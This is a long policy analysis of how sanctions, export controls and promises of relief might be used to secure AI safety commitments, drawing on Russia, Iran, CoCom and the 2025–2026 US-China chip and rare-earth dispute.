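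Within days of the invasion, the United States, the European Union and their partners froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. This was the West's most powerful measure, and it had not threatened to use it. They also excluded several large Russian banks from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. European governments had considered steps like these too drastic until they saw Russian troops advancing on Kyiv. The West had responded mildly when Putin annexed Crimea in 2014, so he had good reason to expect a mild response again.

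An open threat to freeze Russia's central bank reserves might have given Putin more to fear, but it would also have given the bank time to move the money. Western governments could therefore hardly use the freeze both to deter Russia and to surprise it. By saying nothing, they kept the money within reach but gave up whatever chance the threat had of preventing the war.

#### What Russia prepared for and how it adapted

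Russia had been preparing for sanctions since 2014, but it misjudged which ones it would face. It built its own payment systems and increased its reserves from less than $400 billion in 2015 to more than $600 billion in early 2022. It also cut the dollar's share of those reserves from nearly half in 2017 to less than a fifth in 2021, buying gold, yuan and euros instead. Russia expected euros to be safer than dollars because Europe seemed unlikely to risk its energy supplies, but Europe joined the freeze, so the euros were no safer.

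Russia's economy held up far better than most forecasters expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund predicted that it would shrink by 8.5% that year, but the fall was closer to 1 or 2%, and strong growth followed in 2023 and 2024, much of it from military spending. The central bank limited how much money people could take abroad, oil prices were high, and trading companies in third countries re-exported Western goods to Russia.

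Russia's financial adaptation was quick but incomplete. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* reports that between 90 and 99% of Russian trade with China is settled in roubles and yuan, and that Russia expanded the use of SPFS, its own bank messaging system. But most SPFS traffic is still domestic, and payments in roubles or yuan between two countries don't replace a currency that everyone accepts. The dollar was still involved in 89% of foreign exchange trades.

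Oil took longer to address. The European Union embargoed most Russian oil in December 2022, and the G7 countries barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. By the middle of 2023 Russia's oil revenue was about half what it had been a year earlier. Russia responded by assembling a fleet of old tankers that did not need Western insurance and by selling more oil to India and China. The United States also had to soften its pressure in April 2026, when the Treasury allowed Russian crude already loaded on ships to reach its buyers for fear of a jump in world prices. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that buyers will now expect Washington to give way whenever the market tightens.

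The sanctions made the war more expensive for Russia and froze money whose earnings have helped support Ukraine, but they did not make Putin withdraw, and his army was still fighting three years after the invasion.

Imposing the sanctions on Russia earlier, say in December 2021, might not have prevented the invasion. Russia would have started the war with its reserves already frozen and two months of disrupted imports, but the army gathered at the border already had its weapons and fuel, and Putin would have had less left to lose. The full package also wasn't available then, because European governments agreed to it only after the attack. The United States could have done much less alone.

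Europe missed a better opportunity years earlier. If it had reduced its dependence on Russian gas after 2014, it could have credibly threatened to cut off the energy trade without imposing any sanctions before the invasion. This would have required spending on terminals and pipelines, but Russia would have had no sanctions to adapt to, though it might have looked for Asian customers sooner.

### What carries over to AI

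A small or brief restriction can push buyers to adapt almost as much as a severe one. The United States limited soybean exports for only a few months, and Japan's export controls on South Korea never stopped the chip factories there, but both led customers and governments to invest for years in alternative supplies. Buyers reacted more to learning that they could be cut off than to the quantity they lost. This weakens the case for using a minor AI restriction merely to send a signal.

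Outsiders are bad at predicting how quickly a target will adapt. American officials overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb, and forecasters in 2022 underestimated how long the Russian economy could hold up under sanctions. A government bargaining over AI is safest with a plan that still makes sense if its leverage lasts half or twice as long as it expects.

Holding back does not guarantee that leverage will last. Stalin started his crash atomic bomb programme without any explicit American threat, and Russia prepared for eight years before the main sanctions arrived. Both expected a serious conflict with the United States whatever Washington did. Japan did not expect such a conflict with its supplier in 1973, and South Korea hardly expected one in 2019, so restraint would have preserved much more trust and trade in those cases. China is now closer to the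 Soviet and Russian position, while friendlier buyers of American chips are closer to Japan's.

These five cases are famous, and a different five might support a different conclusion. Quiet threats that worked are especially likely to be missing. A strict limit on AI training would need intrusive inspections of a rival's most valuable technology, and none of the five cases produced them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. That record strengthens the case for starting with concessions that leave a rival's capabilities intact.

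AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect when to use leverage. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days, so the US government knew that its monopoly was over. A developer could train a dangerous model without a comparable sign. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear developments are easier for outsiders to verify, and that private companies lead AI research, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes. A deal between governments would therefore have to bind companies that had not signed it.

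They also argue that additional nuclear weapons add less strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while AI has no obvious point after which further progress matters less. If so, a Chinese model that matched this year's best American one would not end American leverage as abruptly as the 1949 test ended the monopoly, because China would still want the chips for the next model. The lack of such a point would also make both governments more reluctant to stop, since each could always hope that another year of development would put it ahead.

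## Designing the pressure and the promise to lift it

A government that threatens to cut off a rival's chips unless it admits inspectors is also promising to keep the chips coming if it does. A rival that expects to be cut off either way gains nothing by complying, so the government should plan how it will lift the pressure before it applies any.

### Why a strong threat can fail

Pauly (2024) calls this problem the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. Steps that make a government's threat more believable can make its promise of restraint less believable. For example, the automatic cut-off law described earlier would be hard to undo once the target had complied.

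The earlier model assumed that the target trusted Washington to keep its promise. In that model, a cut-off would cost the target 80 units and accepting inspections would cost it 40. Suppose instead that the target sees a 90% chance of a cut-off if it refuses and a 20% chance even if it complies. Refusing then costs it 72 units on average and complying costs 56 (40 for the inspections and 16 for the risk), so it complies. If Washington then passes the automatic law, the chance of a cut-off after a refusal rises to 100%, but the chance after compliance rises to 60%, because Congress might never repeal the law. Refusing now costs 80 units and complying costs 88 on average, so the target refuses even though it fully believes the threat.

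The target concedes only if the gap between the two chances is larger than its loss from conceding divided by its loss from the cut-off, which here is 40/80, or 50 percentage points. The gap was 70 points before the law and 40 afterwards. A harsher cut-off needs a smaller gap. If the target lost 160 units from it, any gap above 25 points would be enough.

This may be why some targets give in to very severe threats without much reassurance. In *When Do Threats Work?* (2025), the introduction to his book on coercion, Pauly describes how Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. But Iran gave up only part of the programme and moved the rest into work it could more easily deny.

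Pauly gives three main reasons why a target may expect punishment after complying. One is that the same punishment is used to back several demands. In the 1970s and 1980s South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because its leaders expected to stay under sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about the bomb. American restrictions on Chinese technology companies have a similar problem. Washington has blacklisted some of them over Iran, the treatment of the Uyghurs and the South China Sea, so Beijing could admit inspectors to its data centres and those companies could still stay on the list. Washington would do better to name the controls it would lift in return for inspections.

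A target may also fear someone other than the government it is dealing with, such as a hostile legislature or a third country. Pauly advises governments to win over these potential spoilers, compensate them or shut them out, so that the target can see who controls the punishment.

Complying can also reveal secrets that invite more punishment. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes but admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew. During the 1990s, Saddam Hussein came to believe that nothing would end the sanctions, and he told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The United States and Britain handled Libya better in 2003. They privately showed Libyan officials what they had learned about a nuclear smuggling network, so that a confession would reveal little they didn't already know. With China, Washington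 could share its own estimate of smuggled chips and promise not to penalize any that Beijing declared.

Breaking such a promise can damage later negotiations with other countries. In 2011, eight years after Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his weapons programmes, American and British aircraft helped overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

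Adding demands once a target starts to give way does similar damage. In 1941 the United States, which supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, imposed an embargo to restrain Japanese expansion. By Pauly's account, Japanese negotiators offered significant concessions in August and September, but President Roosevelt kept adding conditions, including ten new demands on 26 November. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would never end and went to war. Pauly accepts that this cannot fully explain why a fanatical, militaristic government chose war. Still, a government that wants a register of chips now and inspectors later should state both demands at the start.

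#### An experiment on power and restraint

In historical cases, it is hard to separate a target's doubts about the promise from its doubts about the threat. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tried to separate them with a March 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents imagined advising the US government in a 2025 scenario in which China demanded that the US recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku islands and threatened to pressure nearby American forces if it refused.

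The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China was militarily stronger in the region, and others that the United States was. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Respondents then rated how likely China was to act if the United States refused and how likely it was to cause trouble even if the United States gave in. They also said how firmly the United States should resist.

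On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority made the threat 0.40 points more credible and the promise 0.18 points less credible. A record of restraint made the promise 0.34 points more credible and had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

These effects are modest, and ordinary Americans imagining a crisis are a weak guide to how Chinese leaders would behave in a real one. Power also helped the coercer overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. But Cebul and colleagues point out that power could hurt the coercer overall if the target already believed the threat. Beijing is probably closer to that position, since Washington has restricted its chip supply for years. Beijing would learn little from another show of resolve, but evidence that compliance brings lasting relief could change its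 decision.

### Staged relief, expiry and snapback

Promising to lift sanctions is harder than promising not to use military force. Pauly explains in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (2025), the conclusion of his book, that armies are often idle during negotiations, so a government only has to promise to leave them idle. Sanctions are usually already in force, so the government has to promise to lift them, often against opposition at home. Between 2009 and 2019, the US Treasury's sanctions office added twice as many names to its lists as it removed. The difficulty of lifting sanctions is another reason to hold a measure in reserve, because a government that has only threatened a cut-off can keep its promise not to impose it by doing nothing.

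A threat is most reassuring to its target when compliance would remove the government's reason for carrying it out. If Washington withholds chips because it cannot see what Chinese data centres are training, inspections would remove much of its motive. But inspections would not remove a desire to stay ahead of China, so if that is the motive, Beijing would be right to worry that Washington would keep withholding chips even after inspectors arrived.

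Staged relief, such as the small lots of chips discussed earlier, is weakest at the last stage, when the target has received everything and loses nothing by breaking its word. A deal should therefore include an ongoing benefit, such as repairs, software updates or access to each new generation of chips.

Automatic expiry can apply to the pressure or to the relief. A control that lapses after a year unless officials renew it reassures the target, because relief then needs no unpopular vote, but a target with a large stockpile may just wait for it to lapse. If the relief expires instead, as with a licence that lapses every six months, the pressure continues, but the target has to trust officials to renew the licence. Making renewal automatic when inspectors certify compliance can reduce the need for that trust, because officials then need a reason to stop it.

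Snapback reverses relief if the target breaks the deal. The best-known example comes from the Iran nuclear deal, which used all three designs.

### What happened to the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection. Pauly credits the agreement to several kinds of reassurance. The Obama administration separated its nuclear demands, and the sanctions attached to them, from its complaints about Iranian missiles and foreign policy. Congress passed a law limiting its own role in approving sanctions relief. Israel, which might have attacked Iran regardless of what it agreed to, had decided for the time being not to strike alone. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their main nuclear sanctions.

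UN Security Council Resolution 2231 provided the snapback, which worked in three steps:

1. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another participant had seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief.
3. If it passed none, the old UN sanctions returned.

Russia or China can normally veto new sanctions, but here a single American, British or French veto could bring the old ones back.

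Iran had no comparable protection. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Because one president had granted relief through waivers, without a new law, the next could withdraw it. Iran's main remedy was to take back its own concessions. From 2019 it exceeded one limit after another, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

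Britain, France and Germany held snapback in reserve through six years of Iranian breaches because they still hoped to save the deal and the mechanism could not impose a small penalty for a small breach. Their right to use it would expire on 18 October 2025. The expiry date was meant to reassure Iran, but it gave the Europeans a reason to use their leverage before they lost it. In late August, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, they began the 30-day process for restoring sanctions. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not satisfy them, attempts to extend the relief failed in the Security Council, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

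Russia, China and Iran rejected snapback as invalid. Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that a year later, the UN committee that should oversee the sanctions was not functioning. Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the two countries wanted it to stay inactive. Snapback had stopped Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions.

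The dispute has also made relief harder to deliver. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 that ended more than three months of war and allowed 60 days for further negotiation. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) explains that the economic relief Iran wanted depended partly on the divided Security Council. A president who promised to end the restored UN sanctions could not do it alone, because that would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

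The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal* reports that talks in early November also ended without a breakthrough. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran still refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad as part of a deal. A country that expects sanctions to return has good reason to keep uranium it could not easily get back, though Iran may also want to keep the option of building a bomb.

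An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems. It could grade its penalties, such as withholding the next shipment of chips for a late declaration and stopping all supplies for a hidden training run. It could also give the target a snapback of its own, with inspections stopping automatically if relief stops without a finding of breach. The right to snapback should last as long as the limits it protects.

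Thirty days may also be too long for AI, since a developer could finish a large part of a training run while diplomats argue. The agreement could suspend access to some computing power as soon as inspectors raise a serious complaint, then give the target extra computing time if the complaint turns out to be wrong.

### Relief that the holder can take back

Snapback cannot recover chips that the target already has, so how much leverage the government keeps after a deal depends on what kind of relief it gives.

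| Relief | What the holder can withdraw after a breach | What the target may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Future chips, repairs and updates | Losing access to the next generation |
| Rented computing | All of it, within a day or so | A cut-off halfway through training, and a foreign company learning about its work |
| Licensed access to a model | Further use, but not what the target has already learned from the model's answers | Monitoring, or changes to the model |
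| Chips with built-in usage controls | Use of the chips, if the target cannot disable the controls | A hidden off switch or a way to spy on its data centres |

Built-in controls could make a sold chip almost as easy to take back as a rented one. Hardware-enabled guarantees are mechanisms in or attached to a chip that limit what its owner can do with it or prove how the owner has used it. A simple version might require a new digital permit every few months and slow the chip down without one. More flexible versions could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on training, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites an estimate that these might need several more years of development. The owner also physically holds the chips and has plenty of time to look for ways around the controls.

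Congress is considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism that shows whether exported chips have gone somewhere they should not. Location checks or periodic audits could satisfy this requirement. The rule would help to find smuggled chips, but it would not by itself give the US government a way to switch them off. Rehman, who has no legal background, rightly objects that owners could move chips before an expected audit. Inspectors checking a limit on training would need to arrive at short notice for the same reason.

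A target will usually value relief less if it can be revoked. Suppose a batch of chips would give a Chinese developer benefits worth 20 units a year for four years, or 80 in all. Washington offers to rent it the same capacity instead. If the developer expects a 25% chance at the end of each year that Washington will cut it off even though China has complied, the rented capacity is worth only about 55 units. Washington would have to offer nearly 50% more capacity to match the value of a sale.

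In return, Washington keeps more leverage. If China breaks the deal after one year, a developer that bought the chips would still get another 60 units of benefit from them, while one that rented them would get no more.

China might refuse revocable relief even at a generous price, because foreign companies could learn what Chinese developers were training and Washington could cut those developers off during an unrelated crisis. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" in its chips. Nvidia denied that they had any. Beijing would also have good reason to keep paying for Huawei's chips as insurance, so revocable relief would slow the search for a substitute less than ordinary sales would.

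A compromise would be to put the chips in a third country that both governments trust. The operator there would supply Chinese developers and stop only if inspectors, or a panel chosen by both sides, found a breach. Washington could no longer cut off access at will, so Beijing would have less reason to fear a cut-off. The two governments could also combine a small number of sold chips with a larger amount of rented capacity, so that a sudden cut-off would hurt Chinese developers without stopping their ordinary work.

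### How a leading state can show restraint

A promise is especially hard to believe when the country making it expects to become much stronger. Patell and Guest consider an extreme case, in which rivals fear that the United States will use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and so might attack first. A pacing deal could raise a milder version of this fear. If China accepted a limit on training while it was behind, it would worry about what the United States might do with its lead.

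Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do to show that it would not exploit such an advantage. In their basic model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. If the gain were 100 units and the penalty 60, the government would promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough, then break its word and accept the penalty.

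Spending money in advance can make a threat more believable, but in this model it does not do the same for a promise of restraint. An aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from seeming harmless, so it would be willing to spend the same amount.

Two other problems weaken the promise over time. A penalty that looks enormous today could become trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Officials who sincerely promise restraint may change their minds or leave office.

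One of the more promising proposals is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The right number of chips is hard to choose, and a state with overwhelming power might take them back by force. For a pacing deal, both countries could deposit a fixed share of their computing power, perhaps a fifth, so that the deposit would grow with what each might gain by cheating.

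Patell and Guest also suggest measures that need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand a larger say before any first strike, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Several of these measures together might reassure a rival that was unsure whether the United States would dominate it, though none would reassure a rival that was already certain.

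A promise not to restart a chip cut-off is much easier to make credible than a promise not to exploit world-changing power. Washington would gain far less by breaking the chip promise, so lost sales, angry allies and a vote in Congress might be enough to deter it.

### Keeping allies in the coalition

Even a credible American promise may not persuade the target, because Washington does not control all of the pressure. The target suffers less if the Netherlands or Japan keeps selling it chipmaking equipment, and it may not get the promised relief if either country refuses to lift its controls after a deal.

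The allies had a similar arrangement during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through an informal group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw three lessons from CoCom for current policy towards China.

The list of banned goods tends to grow because almost any advanced product can have a military use, each foreign crisis brings calls for new restrictions, and politicians compete to look tough. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States urged its partners to tighten controls even on personal computers with common commercial uses. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives allied companies more reason to look for exceptions.

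Controls also leak through exceptions and violations. During the 1970s CoCom members asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and the more the United States requested for its own companies, the more its partners requested for theirs. One violation can also lead to another. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine refused to sell advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union until it learned that French companies were selling similar ones. It then sold them together with a Norwegian company, and the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarines.

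It is hard to say how much CoCom achieved. In 1978 a Pentagon official estimated that the controls had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy was a bigger obstacle than the controls, because it was bad at using foreign technology. Chinese companies are much better at using it.

The third lesson is that pressure on allies can do more damage than pressure on the target. In the early 1980s the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts, and the Soviet Union hardly suffered.

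Cooperation on export controls is harder today than during the Cold War because America's allies have more trade to lose. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The allies also have no common body that announces controls everywhere at once, so Chinese companies have stockpiled goods between an American announcement and an allied one.

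Lind and Mastanduno advise against creating a new CoCom, because it would force hesitant governments to choose a side. Their pessimism applies most to controls that must last for decades. A coalition seeking a safety concession might need to hold together for only a few years, but it would have to agree on when to lift the controls. CoCom's members disliked American attempts to use shared controls for wider political aims, so Washington would have to persuade its allies that a limit on AI is a security goal they share.

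#### The MATCH Act

The United States is now trying to make its allies tighten their controls. Lind and Mastanduno report that in 2025 the Trump administration pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop engineers from ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron from maintaining their machines in China. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. According to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), it would press allies to match American rules and let Washington restrict their equipment itself if they refused. The act could stop sales of ASML's immersion lithography machines to China and the supply of spare parts and servicing for those already there.

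The losses would fall unevenly. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Japan's Nikon, which also makes immersion machines, could win some of those orders if the Netherlands acted alone, so the Dutch have good reason to insist that Japan restrict its companies too. ASML, which has sales to protect, argues that a ban would speed up Chinese development of similar machines.

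Dutch politicians have openly opposed the MATCH Act. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that members of parliament warned Congress the bill could undermine the technological lead Congress wanted to protect, while Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought support from other European governments. The Dutch government says it should decide for itself what Dutch companies export.

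As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed the act. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the act's supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, but that Senator Ruben Gallego thought it too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. Other chip restrictions had gained support. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

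The threat behind the MATCH Act may well get the Dutch and Japanese to cooperate for a while, since their companies rely on American parts and software. It also gives those companies a reason to remove American technology from their products. After Washington tightened export rules on the American satellite industry, its share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno, as foreign companies designed American parts out. Paying ASML and its Japanese competitors for part of their lost sales would cost Washington money but use up less of its leverage over them than the threat would.

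A ban on servicing chipmaking machines would put pressure on Chinese foundries because they can stockpile spare parts but still need outside engineers to install them. To use that pressure for a safety concession, Congress would need to let the president waive the ban in return for verified limits on AI. The United States would also have to agree beforehand with the Netherlands and Japan on what China must do to get the engineers back. Otherwise China could admit inspectors and still be refused service by the Dutch, or get its machines repaired without admitting inspectors.

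## The United States and China over chips and rare earths, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and December 2026 the United States and China repeatedly restricted each other's supplies of chips and rare earths, then eased many of the restrictions in return for relief from the other side. They took up AI safety late in the talks and on a separate track. Neither government has publicly offered to lift a restriction in exchange for a safety commitment.

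### From the H20 ban to the October truce

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The requirement covered every destination, so Beijing could slow deliveries to particular factories without announcing an embargo. Later that month, Washington told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped the sales. By then, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145%, and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%.

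In Geneva in May 2025, the United States and China each agreed to cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. Chinese rare earths still arrived slowly, so Washington restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, then lifted those restrictions after Beijing agreed in London in June to speed up its export licences. The United States had imposed new restrictions in order to trade them away, and in return it got partial relief from a Chinese measure that was itself a response to American tariffs.

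In July Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and in August it set terms. Trump first wanted 20% of the revenue from Chinese sales, and Bauerle Danzman reports that he settled for 15% after negotiating with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The deal also covered the MI308, a similar chip from AMD, according to RANE (2025), a risk analysis firm. Matt Pottinger, who helped design Trump's first-term China policy, signed an open letter calling the reversal "a strategic misstep", according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). Nvidia could offer only money in return. There is no sign that anyone asked Beijing for a commitment on AI, which it could have given.

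The two governments exchanged measures more quickly in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. This "affiliates rule" closed a loophole that had let blacklisted Chinese companies buy through their subsidiaries. Ten days later China added more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over some foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump then threatened a further 100% tariff.

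On 30 October, in South Korea, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and Beijing suspended its October controls. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes this exchange as "freeze-for-freeze". The United States also halved one of its tariffs, and China promised to buy soybeans. China's April licensing system stayed in place, but Beijing agreed to apply it more generously.

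By the time of the suspension, the affiliates rule had been in force for about six weeks, and most of the October controls had not yet taken effect. In that sense both governments preserved their leverage. But companies on both sides had seen how far the restrictions could reach, so they still had a reason to look for other suppliers.

### The H200 and China's reluctance to buy

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell more powerful chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The main chip was the H200. The Commerce Department set out the terms in January 2026. It would consider applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Exports to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to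 test the chips. Buyers had to keep the chips from military users and screen anyone using them remotely.

These conditions protected American customers and limited military use, but they imposed no model safety requirements on Chinese developers. The Commerce Department could have added a requirement to report large training runs.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) could find nothing that China had given Trump in return for the H200 licences. He had already won the October truce without offering chips, so it saw "little strategic logic" in handing them over six weeks later. The licences might have earned some goodwill that helped the truce survive, but the United States cannot hold Beijing to a concession that Beijing never acknowledged.

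China then bought far less than Washington was willing to sell. In the autumn of 2025, its internet regulator had already told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes. FDD says Beijing reportedly planned to limit purchases of the newly approved chips and exclude them from subsidies. The Carnegie Endowment expected officials to make companies keep using Huawei's chips, with foreign chips filling the gaps. By September 2026 the licensed chips were still not selling, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

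The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) concludes that China doesn't want the chips. This is truer of the government than of Chinese companies, which kept renting American chips in Southeast Asia. Beijing may have refused the chips to protect Huawei's sales or to hold out for something better. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since Washington offered the H200 only months after Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20. If refusing brings a better offer without further concessions from China, Beijing has an incentive to refuse again.

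Beijing's refusals to let companies buy chips also limit what Washington can get by offering them. If Washington offers 500,000 chips in return for inspections, but Beijing would let companies buy only 100,000, the offer is worth about a fifth of what an American negotiator might assume from the companies' demand.

### When the truce came due

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it would run until 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports Bessent's view that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products.

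Beijing published its side of the extension on 9 November. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended but left a 10% tariff in force. China also renewed its waivers for certain critical minerals and continued to suspend measures against 11 companies on one blacklist and 16 on another. According to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Washington extended its suspension of the affiliates rule.

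Each side could still hurt the other. American courts had struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, and his officials planned to replace them using Section 301, a law on unfair trade practices. China warned that it would adjust its own tariffs in response.

A week later Washington imposed its biggest new chip restriction of Trump's second term, extending export controls to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

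Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about ten years on that many chips. A developer could try to combine many small rentals, but the rule counts together the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one.

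The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American-owned operators. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

A scandal strongly influenced the timing. Huang had just resigned after scrutiny of his relationship with a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and that Trump said he understood both sides. The administration had apparently held a measure in reserve to protect trade relations, then used it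 for reasons largely unrelated to anything China could offer.

### What each side gained and gave up

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Measures used | H20 ban; controls on chip-design software and ethane; affiliates rule, briefly; remote-access rule | Rare-earth licensing; instructions to companies not to buy Nvidia chips |
| Eased, suspended or traded | H20 ban; software and ethane controls; affiliates rule; the refusal to sell H200s | The October controls on rare earths; some licensing delays; tariffs |
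| What came back | More rare earths; farm purchases; a promised share of chip revenue | Design software; lower tariffs; permission to buy better chips |
| Still available in December 2026 | Tighter limits on equipment and servicing; licences for rented chips; the affiliates rule | Rare-earth licensing; the October controls; other minerals |
| AI safety commitments received | Talks and an incident channel | The same |

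China got more from its leverage than the United States did. Twice, its rare-earth controls brought relief on other matters within weeks, and it kept the licensing system that made those controls possible. It also learned that the Trump administration would trade away restrictions it had justified on national security grounds. The best result for the United States was continued shipments of rare earths, which mattered a great deal to manufacturers but only restored the supplies they had before April 2025.

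The H200 licences were probably Washington's worst trade. Washington gave up its refusal to sell the chips, which gave it leverage only while China still wanted them, and received at most a share of sales that were hardly taking place. It has not yet gained anything from the remote-access rule, but it could still bargain with the licences that data centres now need.

The United States never asked China for a safety concession, so the record is weak evidence of whether China would accept AI limits under pressure. It is better evidence of how China retaliates. Beijing answered the April tariffs in two days and the affiliates rule in ten, but it had not retaliated against the remote-access rule by early December 2026.

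### The AI talks

#### May 2026, Beijing

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". China also promised to address American concerns about shortages of rare earths such as yttrium and neodymium, but did not agree to specific amounts. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that the summit produced few major new deals. According to Stan, the leaders discussed limits on AI but signed nothing.

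#### September 2026, Washington

The White House put its first AI commitments in writing after Xi's visit on 24 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Nobody had specified which incidents should trigger a message or what each government would have to disclose.

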